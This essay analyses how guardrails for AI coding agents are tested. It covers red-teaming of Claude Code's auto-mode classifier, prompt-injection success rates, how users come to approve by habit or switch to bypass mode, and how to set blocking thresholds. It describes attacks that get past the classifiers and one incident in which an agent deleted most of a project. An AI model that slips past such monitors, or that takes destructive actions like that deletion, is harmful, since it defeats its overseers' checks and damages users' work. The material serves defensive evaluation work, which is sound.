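Across eight unprotected models, attacks succeeded in 32% to 81% of scenarios, counting partial successes. These rates are higher than a random set of scenarios would give, because Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidates and kept only those in which an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. The benchmark is therefore better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often a model would fail in use.

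### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

Finding attacks is only useful to a guardrail's developer if the resulting fixes also stop new attacks. In 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested this on Claude Code's auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic.

Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier would block them. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public and what uncommitted work it contains. Apollo then retested auto mode on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic had not been given.

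On the held-out set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 2% matters more than it may seem to, because it applies to a much larger group of attacks. If the old miss rate is m, the new one is:

new miss rate = m × 0.5 + (1 − m) × 0.02

For an old miss rate of m = 12%, the new miss rate is 7.8%, of which 1.8 percentage points are new misses. If the old miss rate had been below about 4%, the same change would have raised it. Developers who only check whether a fix stops the attacks that prompted it won't notice the new misses.

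Some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance. Auto mode's classifier doesn't always give the same verdict on the same action, so retesting an unchanged version would also catch some attacks it had missed and miss some it had caught. Chance affects the fall in the overall rate less, because chance changes in the two directions tend to cancel out. But they cancel only partly here, since Apollo had picked the shared attacks because they succeeded. Rerunning the old version alongside the new one would separate the effect of the fix from chance.

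Anthropic does not give the number of attacks, the miss rate on the held-out set alone, or the false-block rate before and after the change. The false-block rate is the most important omission, because a classifier can catch more attacks just by blocking more of everything. The 7% is a rate per inserted attack, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker with a given number of attempts would get through.

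Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists the questions that came up in the pilot. One is when a guardrail should step in, since an agent might write a risky change into a file and run or publish it several steps later. Blocking the first step interrupts work that may never cause harm, but waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm. A tester who inserts only the first step may record a miss even though the guardrail would have blocked a later step. The other questions are what counts as a user's authorization, where information may safely go, and how much the guardrail should see. More context can help it decide but also gives attackers more ways to influence it.

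### Ten rounds of attack and training

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, automated a similar cycle and repeated it ten times. Their guardrail is a small open model, Qwen3-14B. It reads a written policy, the user's request and the agent's proposed action, and decides whether to allow the action. The policies contain rules such as a limit on the size of a transfer. In each round:

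1. An attacker model writes requests meant to make the agent break a rule, using an archive of strategies that worked before.
2. An agent that hasn't seen the policy proposes actions in response, and the guardrail judges them.
3. The system runs the valid actions in a sandbox, including those the guardrail would have blocked, and labels each one as a violation or not.
4. The guardrail trains on equal numbers of violations and permitted actions, including its own misses and false blocks.
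5. The attacker adds new strategies to its archive if they pass a test on the training scenarios.

The final test used new scenarios, with 535 episodes that contained a violation and 535 that did not. An attack succeeded if any forbidden action ran before the guardrail blocked something. A harmless episode counted as a false block if the guardrail blocked at least one action in it.

| Guardrail | Successful attacks | Harmless episodes with a block |
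|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Ten rounds, fixed archive | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Ten rounds, growing archive | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Training with the growing archive stopped about 61 more attacks and blocked about 21 more harmless episodes. This trade looks good when half of all episodes contain an attack, but worse when attacks are rare. If only 100 of 100,000 episodes contained an attack, the trained guardrail would, at the same rates, stop about 11 more attacks and block about 3,900 more harmless episodes. Reporting only the fall in the share of attacks missed, from 19.6% to 8.2%, would leave out this increase in blocked harmless episodes.

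Most of the improvement came from training on fresh examples, since the attack success rate fell by nearly half even in the run where the attacker's archive of strategies stayed fixed. In the other run, the archive grew from 18 strategies to 25, and the success rate was another 2.6 points lower. That extra gain depends on how the guardrail's answers are counted. The guardrail can block an action or ask for verification, and the test counted only a block as stopping the attack. Of the 15 attacks that only the guardrail trained on the growing archive blocked, the one trained on the fixed archive had asked for verification in 13. When Shang and colleagues counted those requests as blocks too, the guardrail trained on the fixed archive missed one fewer attack than the other.

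The final test used fixed attacks despite the adaptive training, so the 8.2% doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed after studying the finished guardrail. To measure that, Shang and colleagues would have to freeze the guardrail and let the attacker keep adapting. They also trained each version only once, so another run might give different results.

False blocks can increase more in unfamiliar settings. In a small trial with simulated tools outside the training environment, the attack success rate fell from 20.0% to 2.2%, while the false-block rate rose by about 13 percentage points.

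### No successes in 720 attempts

Apollo tested auto mode's classifier on actions supplied to it. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs attacked the whole system, so an attack had to both mislead the agent and get past the guardrail. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios, all withheld from Anthropic, 10 times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

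By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent attempts puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. But the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are much alike. If they nearly always have the same outcome, the test has only 72 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 4%. The 4% bound is the better guide to how the system would handle a new scenario.

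The attacks also came from a search against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and stayed the same in every run instead of adapting to auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, a security researcher succeeded with an attack outside this set. That one success shows that the rate is not zero, though it could still be below 4%, or even below 0.4%.

The test shows even less about what the guardrail added. With permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which would fit 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. At that rate, a guardrail that did nothing would have had about a one in seven chance of recording no successful attacks across all three models.

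If the guardrail did stop two attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 78% on its miss rate for such attacks. The strong result is due almost entirely to the models, which ignored the planted instructions before any action reached the classifier. Auto mode also scans tool results for injected instructions and warns the agent about them, so those warnings, rather than the classifier, may have stopped the two attacks.

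Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where the results are more informative about the guardrail. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's reviewing model switched on. If the agent behaved the same way in both modes, the reviewer stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. These figures are limited as a comparison of the two products because the test used its own browser tools, which left out both companies' built-in browser protections, and because OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

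The 5.83% is the success rate per attempt, or 42 successes in 720 attempts. Those successes could have come from as few as 5 scenarios or as many as 42, so an attacker with ten attempts at each scenario would have succeeded in between 7% and 58% of the scenarios. Publishing the number of scenarios with at least one success would have given the exact percentage.

### Crediting the guardrail or the agent

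An attack can fail because the agent ignored it, because the agent tried and couldn't finish, or because the guardrail blocked it. A success rate treats these the same. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, separated them by recording every exchange between an agent and its model, then having another agent classify the outcome, with people settling the unclear cases. In the main experiment, three agent programs and five models faced 900 attacks:

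| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model started the harmful part, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model went through with it, but the agent program's protections blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack reached its goal | 243 | 27.0% |

The program's protections, such as lists of permitted commands, stopped 82 of the 325 attacks that reached them, or 25%. The overall failure rate for attacks was higher, at 73%, because it includes attacks that never reached those protections. Han designed the attacks to produce a mixture of outcomes, so these percentages are not typical of real attacks. It was also sometimes unclear whether a model had stopped by itself or the program had blocked it.

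Counting successful attacks as well as refusals can change which system looks safer. With OpenClaw as the agent program, models refused 35% of attacks, and 24% of attacks succeeded. With Claude Code, models refused 46%, and 45% succeeded. A tester who counted only refusals would have judged Claude Code safer, although attacks succeeded almost twice as often. Han ran Claude Code with other companies' models, so these results don't show how Claude models behave in auto mode.

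Unfinished attacks should have their own category because a more capable model might finish them. Zhang and colleagues record whether the agent goes to the attacker's page, whether it does anything there, and whether it completes the harmful action. If an agent reaches the page but fails to fill in a form, no defense has stopped it. With a more capable model, the attack success rate could rise with no change to the guardrail.

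To measure what a guardrail contributes, a tester can run each attack with the guardrail on and off, starting from the same files and accounts. The guardrail counts as having stopped an attack only if it blocked an action the attack needed and the agent did not reach the same goal another way. The tester has to log each proposed action and the guardrail's verdict, because knowing that no harm occurred doesn't show which part of the system prevented it.

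Testers should rerun attacks without the guardrail, even if those attacks have succeeded before. Dingeto and Leeney tested a guard on scenarios in which an attack had already succeeded at least once. When they reran those attacks without the guard, only 86% to 88% succeeded, because agents don't respond the same way every time. With the guard on, 10% to 11% succeeded. If they had assumed that every attack would succeed without the guard, they would have credited it with stopping attacks that failed by chance. Their guard screens tool results before the agent reads them, so the test measures protection against hostile text. It doesn't show whether a guardrail that checks actions would have caught the harmful ones. The attacks also did not adapt to the guard.

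When an agent ignores nearly every attack, as in the Trajectory Labs test, running more of the same attacks adds little information about the guardrail. Ma and colleagues had the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defense, so every defense scored well. Like Apollo, testers can instead insert the harmful action into a recorded session, as if the agent had fallen for the attack. This measures the guardrail's own miss rate, which will matter if a later model is easier to mislead. The method needs realistic sessions, because an action that fits poorly with the surrounding work is easier to catch.

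## How interruptions and false blocks lead people to switch guardrails off

A guardrail's miss rate applies only while it is running. Many people sometimes run agents without one, and then every dangerous action goes through, however well the guardrail did in tests. If people turn a guardrail off because it annoys them, making it stricter could leave them less protected.

When prompts interrupt people often, some approve them without reading them, some write broad permanent permissions so that fewer prompts appear, and some turn the checks off. According to the news site Claw Times, OpenAI saw all three reactions among its staff using Codex.

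The three reactions do different damage, so a tester needs to measure each one separately. Approving requests out of habit raises the miss rate of human review. Granting a broad permission lowers the share of actions examined, because any action that matches it runs without review. Turning the checks off lets every action through.

### Approving by habit

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 concerned an unwanted action, a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design.

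Following the same people over time gives better evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. Some reviewers may have learned which agents' work they could trust. The study also concerns finished code, which people can still correct, rather than commands about to run.

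Some developers admit that they don't review permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true shares of careless reviewers are probably higher.

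### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic directly measured how often people stop a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

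The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 dangerous commands, or 11.0%. Requiring a person to approve each command as well would have reduced that only to 110, or 10.4%. People refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to recognize as dangerous, which makes a person a poor backup for this classifier.

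People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to make the swap. If the vendor didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

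The artificial setting could have moved the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, but knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes by agents are dangerous only because of what the user did or didn't authorize. A developer who knows the project might catch some of those more easily than a hired tester.

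Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only nine, the classifier could have missed one nearly every time and caught the other eight, and we could infer little from its 89% catch rate about how it would handle a tenth. Anthropic doesn't give either side's false-block rate in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refused every prompt would have caught all 1,053 commands.

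The company had an interest in the outcome, since it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It would be valuable for independent researchers to repeat the study, ideally with developers working on their own projects. But the study's setting would have to account for more than a sixfold difference to reverse the result, which seems unlikely for commands this obvious.

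*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how reviewer fatigue could make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a fixed capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending the reviewer 64% of 125 test actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending all 125 let through 57%. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and no people took part. Assuming that a fresh reviewer catches everything also looks much too generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early on.

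### Comparing flagged sessions

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, the rate of serious, unrequested harm was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison also favors auto mode, but it is weaker evidence.

These percentages depend on how many harmless or mildly harmful sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the system flagged those 63 and 937 other sessions in manual mode, the manual rate would be 6.3%. If it flagged the 63 and 2,562 other sessions in auto mode, the auto mode rate would be 2.4%. Auto mode would look safer even though serious harm was equally common in both. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish serious cases as a share of all sessions in each mode.

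Users also choose the mode to suit the work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each tool call by hand for work on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and manual review will look worse than it is. The comparison also leaves out bypass mode, in which the agent acts without permission checks, so it can't show how much protection people lose by turning the checks off.

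### Broad permanent permissions

According to an Anthropic announcement, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands as of June 2026. Any shell command was allowed by 5%, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether these last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of all users who had in effect allowed everything could be about 48% or about 24%.

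Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, but they take effect again when the user leaves that mode. Someone who switches back to manual approval may therefore get far fewer prompts than expected.

A single click can also create a broad permission. For example, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe an agent that asks to email a financial report. If the user chooses "Always Allow", the agent can later email any file to anyone without asking. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the main tradeoff in current approval systems is that such permissions reduce fatigue but widen access without the user noticing.

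Some of these permissions may be broad only because the prompt offers nothing narrower. Li, Khabra and their coauthors built a prompt that offers narrower permissions, such as allowing searches only within the current folder. In a study with 16 people, participants granted these narrower permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted tool-wide ones in an ordinary interface. The study was small and didn't test whether offering narrower permissions keeps people from turning the checks off.

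Asking people to write their own rules in advance doesn't necessarily protect them either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model referred to them, which included all 7 that overreached. A third group first wrote an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

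| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules failed mainly because most of them, 114 of 140, were "ask" rules, which left the decision for later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, 133 ran after the participant approved a prompt, and only 15 because of an "allow" rule. The study is therefore better evidence about approval than about broad permissions. It also doesn't support a simple fatigue explanation, since the people who approved the most overreaching actions had received far fewer prompts than the first group. However, 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

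The "never" rules also falsely blocked 11 actions that the user's tasks required, about 3% of the required actions in this group.

Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone to bring it closer to the others in size. In the original random sample, the rules group had only 16 people, and they stopped 25 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action (95% interval 10 to 40). The difference between the rules group and the model group is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants had no real money or data at stake.

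### Turning the checks off

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure counts someone who clicked once the same as someone who never uses the checks. The share of interactive sessions that began in bypass mode, 25%, is more useful, though it misses sessions that switched to bypass mode later. Both figures date from before Anthropic made auto mode the default.

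People also turn off prompts for reasons other than annoyance. According to a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, posted on a forum of the investment professionals' association CFA UK, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had apparently stopped checking each step because they preferred to watch the work and step in when something went wrong.

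In the interviews by Salerno and colleagues, one developer who sometimes goes straight to bypass mode complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But in the survey, 22.4% of respondents said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to decide each time.

The 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected show what can happen without checks. Automatic approval was a cause in 80 of them, and an ill-fitting sandbox in 41. Only 158 reports describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or flaws. The 41 sandbox cases include both sandboxes that were too loose and ones that blocked legitimate work.

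Some of the reports connect blocking with users switching guardrails off. Repeated offers to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox pushed users to disable it entirely. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. This was a response to a false block, because the protection had stopped deletions the user wanted. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

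Such reports can't show how often this happens, because people who turn a guardrail off and have no trouble rarely write about it. Comparing the 28% of reports that involve automatic approval with the 25% of sessions that began in bypass mode also can't show whether bypass mode is riskier, because the reports cover 13 different harnesses and many concern flaws that had not yet harmed anyone.

### Whether false blocks have the same effect as prompts

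Most of this evidence is about prompts, which stop the work until somebody answers, even if nothing is wrong. After a false block in auto mode, the agent usually has to retry only once, and the user may never notice. People who would turn off a guardrail that prompts them 50 times a day might therefore tolerate one that wrongly blocks the agent 50 times without interrupting them.

False blocks can also be worse than prompts, because the user may have no way to approve the blocked action. Anthropic says that when one of auto mode's hard rules blocks an action, a user who wants to proceed must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. A false block under these rules therefore gives the user a direct reason to switch the guardrail off, at least temporarily.

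The closest experiment comes from web browsers. Mozilla's *Improving privacy without breaking the web* (2018) describes a study of more than 19,000 volunteer Firefox users. Mozilla assigned each user to one of nine groups, eight with different privacy protections and one with no change. Some protections can break websites by blocking something the site needs, much like a false block. Users could report problems, and they could turn the protection off by leaving the study.

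Only two of the protections led significantly more people to leave. In the unchanged group, 5.1% left, compared with 8.5% in a group whose protection kept data from different websites apart (Savory, Crouch and colleagues, 2017, slides for *Can we improve privacy without breaking the web?*). With about 2,100 people in each group, the difference is 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 5. Mozilla's article gives slightly higher rates, between 5.7% and 9.7% across the groups.

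In Mozilla's unchanged group, 14% of people reported a problem with a website, even though they had no new protection to cause one. Without this group, Mozilla could have attributed all of the 8.5% to the protection. Similarly, some people will turn off an agent's guardrail for reasons unrelated to its errors, so a study needs a comparison group.

Whether users leave seems to depend heavily on what breaks. Of the users who reported a failed login, 82% left the study, compared with 64% of those who reported a payment problem. The rates among everyone affected are probably lower, because people who report a problem tend to be the most annoyed. Blocking did no damage when nothing the user wanted depended on the blocked content. One protection blocked all connections to known trackers, and its users reported slightly fewer problems than the unchanged group, apparently because pages loaded faster.

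The browser study supports the idea that false blocks make people switch protection off, but the effect was only a few percentage points. It could be larger or smaller for agents. The participants had volunteered for a privacy study, and the protections differed in what they blocked as well as in how strict they were.

*Cry Wolf* (2020) comes closer to varying strictness alone. It is a web application for experiments in which people sort security alerts into true and false alarms, and the experimenter can change the share that are false. It measures how accurately people judge the alerts, so a version for agents could test whether false alarms make people approve actions out of habit. It couldn't test whether false alarms make people turn the guardrail off, because participants don't have that option.

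### An experiment that would separate them

A developer with enough users could test the causal claim directly:

1. Assign new users at random to a stricter or a looser setting of the same guardrail. Keep the rules against the most serious harm the same for everyone.
2. Within each group, choose at random what happens after a block. For half of the users, the agent retries on its own. The other half get a prompt.
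3. Measure the false-block rate in each group by labeling a random sample of blocked actions.
4. After 30 days, record who still has the guardrail on.

If the stricter setting leads people to switch guardrails off even when the agent retries on its own, false blocks are themselves a cause. If this happens only among users who get prompts, the cause is the interruption.

Thirty days would be long enough for most users to run into some errors. Someone whose agent makes 100 checked actions on each of 22 working days would get about 9 false blocks at a rate of 0.4%, and about 2 at a rate of 0.1%. A study would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13% in the share who switch guardrails off.

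The developer should compare the groups as originally assigned, including people who stopped using the product, because dropping them could exclude the most annoyed users. The developer should not compare people who met a false block with people who didn't, because heavy users meet more false blocks and also have more reasons to change their settings. If administrators choose the settings for a whole team, the developer should assign whole teams at random and use the team as the unit of analysis.

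A record of who switches guardrails off should distinguish people who leave auto mode to check work by hand, as the engineer at Gusto does for production work, from people who move to bypass mode. It should also show who added broad permissions, since a guardrail can be on and still examine very little.

Making a guardrail stricter changes its misses as well as its false blocks, and a serious miss might also lead a user to change settings. To isolate the effect of false blocks, the developer could give everyone the same setting and, with participants' consent, block a small random share of safe actions in one group. The number of misses would stay about the same.

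Anthropic made auto mode the default, but enterprise customers at first still had to opt in. Comparing how the use of bypass mode changed on each kind of plan could partly test, without a new experiment, whether people turn the checks off less when they get fewer prompts. However, many users would keep the new default whatever they thought of it, so less use of bypass mode might not be due to fewer prompts. The comparison also wouldn't isolate the effect of false blocks.

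### The overall miss rate

The effect of switching off can be combined with the guardrail's own errors in one number. Let b be the share of dangerous actions that occur in sessions with the guardrail off, and let m be the miss rate when it is on. All of the first group go through, along with a fraction m of the rest:

overall miss rate = b + (1 − b) × m

A guardrail that misses little can protect people less than one that misses more:

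| Miss rate when on | Dangerous actions in unguarded sessions | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 43% |
| 17% | 10% | about 25% |

The guardrail with the 5% miss rate would be better only if fewer than about 21% of dangerous actions occurred with it off. These values of b are invented, and nobody has shown that a stricter guardrail would raise b from 10% to 40%. The effects in the browser study were much smaller.

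The miss rate m should cover the whole guardrail, including actions that never reach the classifier. If a broad permission lets some actions skip review, those actions are included in m, because the rest of the session is still protected. Actions taken in bypass mode are included in b. Counting the same action in both would make the guardrail look worse than it is.

The 25% of sessions that began in bypass mode is not an estimate of b, because sessions contain different numbers of dangerous actions. If bypass sessions averaged three times as many as other sessions, perhaps because they ran longer, b would be 50%. If they averaged half as many, perhaps because people mostly used bypass mode in disposable test environments, b would be about 14%. If the guardrail misses 17% of dangerous actions when it is on, the overall miss rate would be about 59% in the first case and 29% in the second.

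To estimate b properly, a developer would have to find dangerous actions in unguarded sessions. With users' permission, it could run the classifier there in shadow mode and label a sample of both flagged and unflagged actions. It would have to sample actions from guarded sessions the same way, because searching one group more thoroughly would distort the ratio.

People who leave the guardrail for manual approval need their own term in the formula. Suppose 10% of dangerous actions occur in bypass mode, 20% under manual approval and 70% under the classifier. If people miss 86% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, and the classifier misses 17%, then:

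overall miss rate = 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.86 + 0.70 × 0.17 = 39%

In this example, manual approval accounts for more of the misses than bypass mode does, even though users who approve actions manually still have a check. If people reviewing their own work missed only 40%, the overall miss rate would be 30%.

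## Choosing a setting and reporting the result

A developer can usually make a guardrail stricter or looser, for example by moving a threshold or removing a second review. A stricter setting tends to reduce misses and add false blocks, so the developer has to decide how many false blocks to accept for each miss prevented.

### The expected cost of errors

Let p be the prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate. If a miss does harm H on average and a false block costs B, then:

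expected cost per action = p × m × H + (1 − p) × f × B

H and B need the same unit, such as money or hours of work. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this formula to show that accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, gives both errors the same weight. Accuracy is therefore a very poor guide for guardrails. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, auto mode's published error rates give it an accuracy of 99.6%, while a guardrail that allowed every action would score 99.99%.

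The formula implies that, per million actions, auto mode would stop 83 dangerous actions and add about 4,000 false blocks, or 48 for each dangerous action stopped. Auto mode is worth having if the average dangerous action does more harm than 48 false blocks. That seems very likely when a false block usually leads to just one retry.

### Auto mode with and without its second stage

Anthropic could make auto mode stricter by treating the first stage's decision as final. At the published rates, misses would fall from 17% to 6.6% and false blocks would rise from 0.4% to 8.5%. The table shows the effect per million actions.

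| Prevalence | Extra misses averted | Extra false blocks | False blocks per miss averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | about 81,000 | about 7,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 104 | about 81,000 | about 780 |

The last column is the break-even value of H/B. If each false block took a person one minute to handle, using the first stage alone at the lower prevalence would be worthwhile only if the average miss it prevented would have done more than 130 hours' worth of damage.

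The figure of 7,800 is rough because it depends on the second stage having released about five of 52 overeager actions. Sampling error in that count alone gives a range of about 4,000 to 19,000. For synthetic data leaks, where the second stage adds fewer misses, the figure is about 21,000. Prevalence matters even more, and Anthropic has not published it.

The formula also gives every false block the same weight, which is wrong when there are many of them. With an 8.5% false-block rate and independent errors, about a quarter of 200-action sessions would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks and go back to prompts. Some users might switch the guardrail off, which would raise the overall miss rate. The case for using the first stage alone is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

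### Setting a threshold

Some guardrails give each action a probability q of being dangerous. Allowing the action has an expected cost of q × H, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × B, so the guardrail should block when:

q > B / (B + H)

Doctors use the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He in effect considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If a miss is 7,800 times as bad as a false block, the threshold should be about 0.013%. A threshold of 50%, which Beno used for every rule, would imply that the two errors are equally bad.

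This holds only if the scores are accurate probabilities, which Beno did not establish. It is safer to measure both error rates at many thresholds on development cases, choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss, and then measure the rates again on a held-out set.

The best setting also depends on what the agent can damage. In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode missed 88.1% of dangerous actions in low-impact environments and 74.7% in high-impact ones. Its false-block rate was 9.2% in low-impact environments and 34.8% in high-impact ones. This fits the formula, which gives a stricter setting where a miss would do more harm, although the intervals for the two miss rates overlap.

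### A separate limit for severe harm

An average value of H can hide the worst outcomes. Suppose 999 of 1,000 misses each result in one lost hour of work and the other results in 10,000, for an average of about 11 hours. A change that prevents 20 minor misses but adds one severe one increases the total loss by 9,980 hours, even though multiplying the 19 fewer misses by the average gives a reduction of about 209 hours.

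Pricing severe harms separately would correct this, but they are so rare that the price would be mostly a guess. Some losses also can't be recovered. A company that loses its only backup may go out of business before it benefits from a low average cost.

The alternative is to cap the miss rate for severe harms first, then choose the setting with the fewest false blocks among those that stay under the cap. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) recommends it for problems such as cancer diagnosis, and notes that giving the two kinds of error different weights does not give comparable control over the more serious one.

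*Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that if the threshold is set so that the measured miss rate equals the cap, the true rate can easily be higher. The review describes a method that builds in a margin by ranking the test cases by score. For a 1% cap with 95% confidence, the tester needs 299 independent severe cases and sets the threshold at the lowest score among them, so that the guardrail blocks them all. With 473 cases, the tester can use the second-lowest score and accept one miss. The guarantee covers new cases of the same kind, but not attackers who adapt.

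A guardrail can also refer doubtful actions to a person. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) studies classifiers with an "undecided" option and limits each kind of error among the cases they decide. A tester who uses this measure also has to report the share of actions referred, since a guardrail that refers everything makes no errors of its own. People may still approve dangerous actions referred to them, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did.

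The miss rate of auto mode's hard rule against data leaks also needs to be measured separately, because the classifier still has to recognize the leak. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Comparing the test methods

A random sample of real traffic gives error rates for ordinary work, as far as the number of dangerous actions allows. The other methods measure different things:

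| | Written test suite | Mutation testing | Fuzzing | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Error rates on chosen cases | Whether the suite detects planted faults | Distinct gaps found by automated search | Attackers' success within a budget |
| Denominator | Dangerous or safe cases in the suite | Faults that change behavior | Inputs or programs searched, which give no miss rate | Goals attempted |
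| Cannot see | Situations nobody wrote a case for | Rules missing from the policy | Errors the oracle can't recognize, inputs the fuzzer can't generate | Attacks beyond the attacker's skill, knowledge or budget |
| Example of cost | Beno: about $944 for 1.43 million requests | Kahani and Bagherzadeh: 29,601 agent runs | Li and colleagues: about 11 minutes per skill | Apollo Research: two weeks |
| Finds false blocks? | Yes, if it includes safe look-alikes | No, but shows whether the suite would | Yes, with a same-effect oracle | Not without added safe tasks |

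Running whole agents need not be expensive. Ji and colleagues' 128 requests cost $16.09 and took about six hours.

All of these methods can miss harm that builds up across sessions, such as when an agent stores a planted instruction in its memory and follows it weeks later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found no benchmark that tests for this kind of harm.

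Averaging the percentages from different methods produces a meaningless number because each is a percentage of something different. Suppose a guardrail misses 6% of the dangerous cases in a suite, the suite fails to detect 25% of planted faults, and attackers reach 20% of their goals in 50 attempts. The average, 17%, would fall if the tester improved the suite or gave the attackers fewer attempts, even though the guardrail had not changed.

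A sensible order is to start with cheap tests and leave the final measurements until the guardrail has stopped changing:

1. Write the test suite and hold out some of its families.
2. Plant faults to check the suite, and add tests for those it fails to detect.
3. Fuzz the guardrail, fix the gaps, and add a family of cases to the suite for each one.
4. Red-team the improved version, keeping some attacks back to test the fixes.
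5. Measure false blocks on real traffic without enforcing the verdicts. This comes after the fixes because any of them may have added false blocks.
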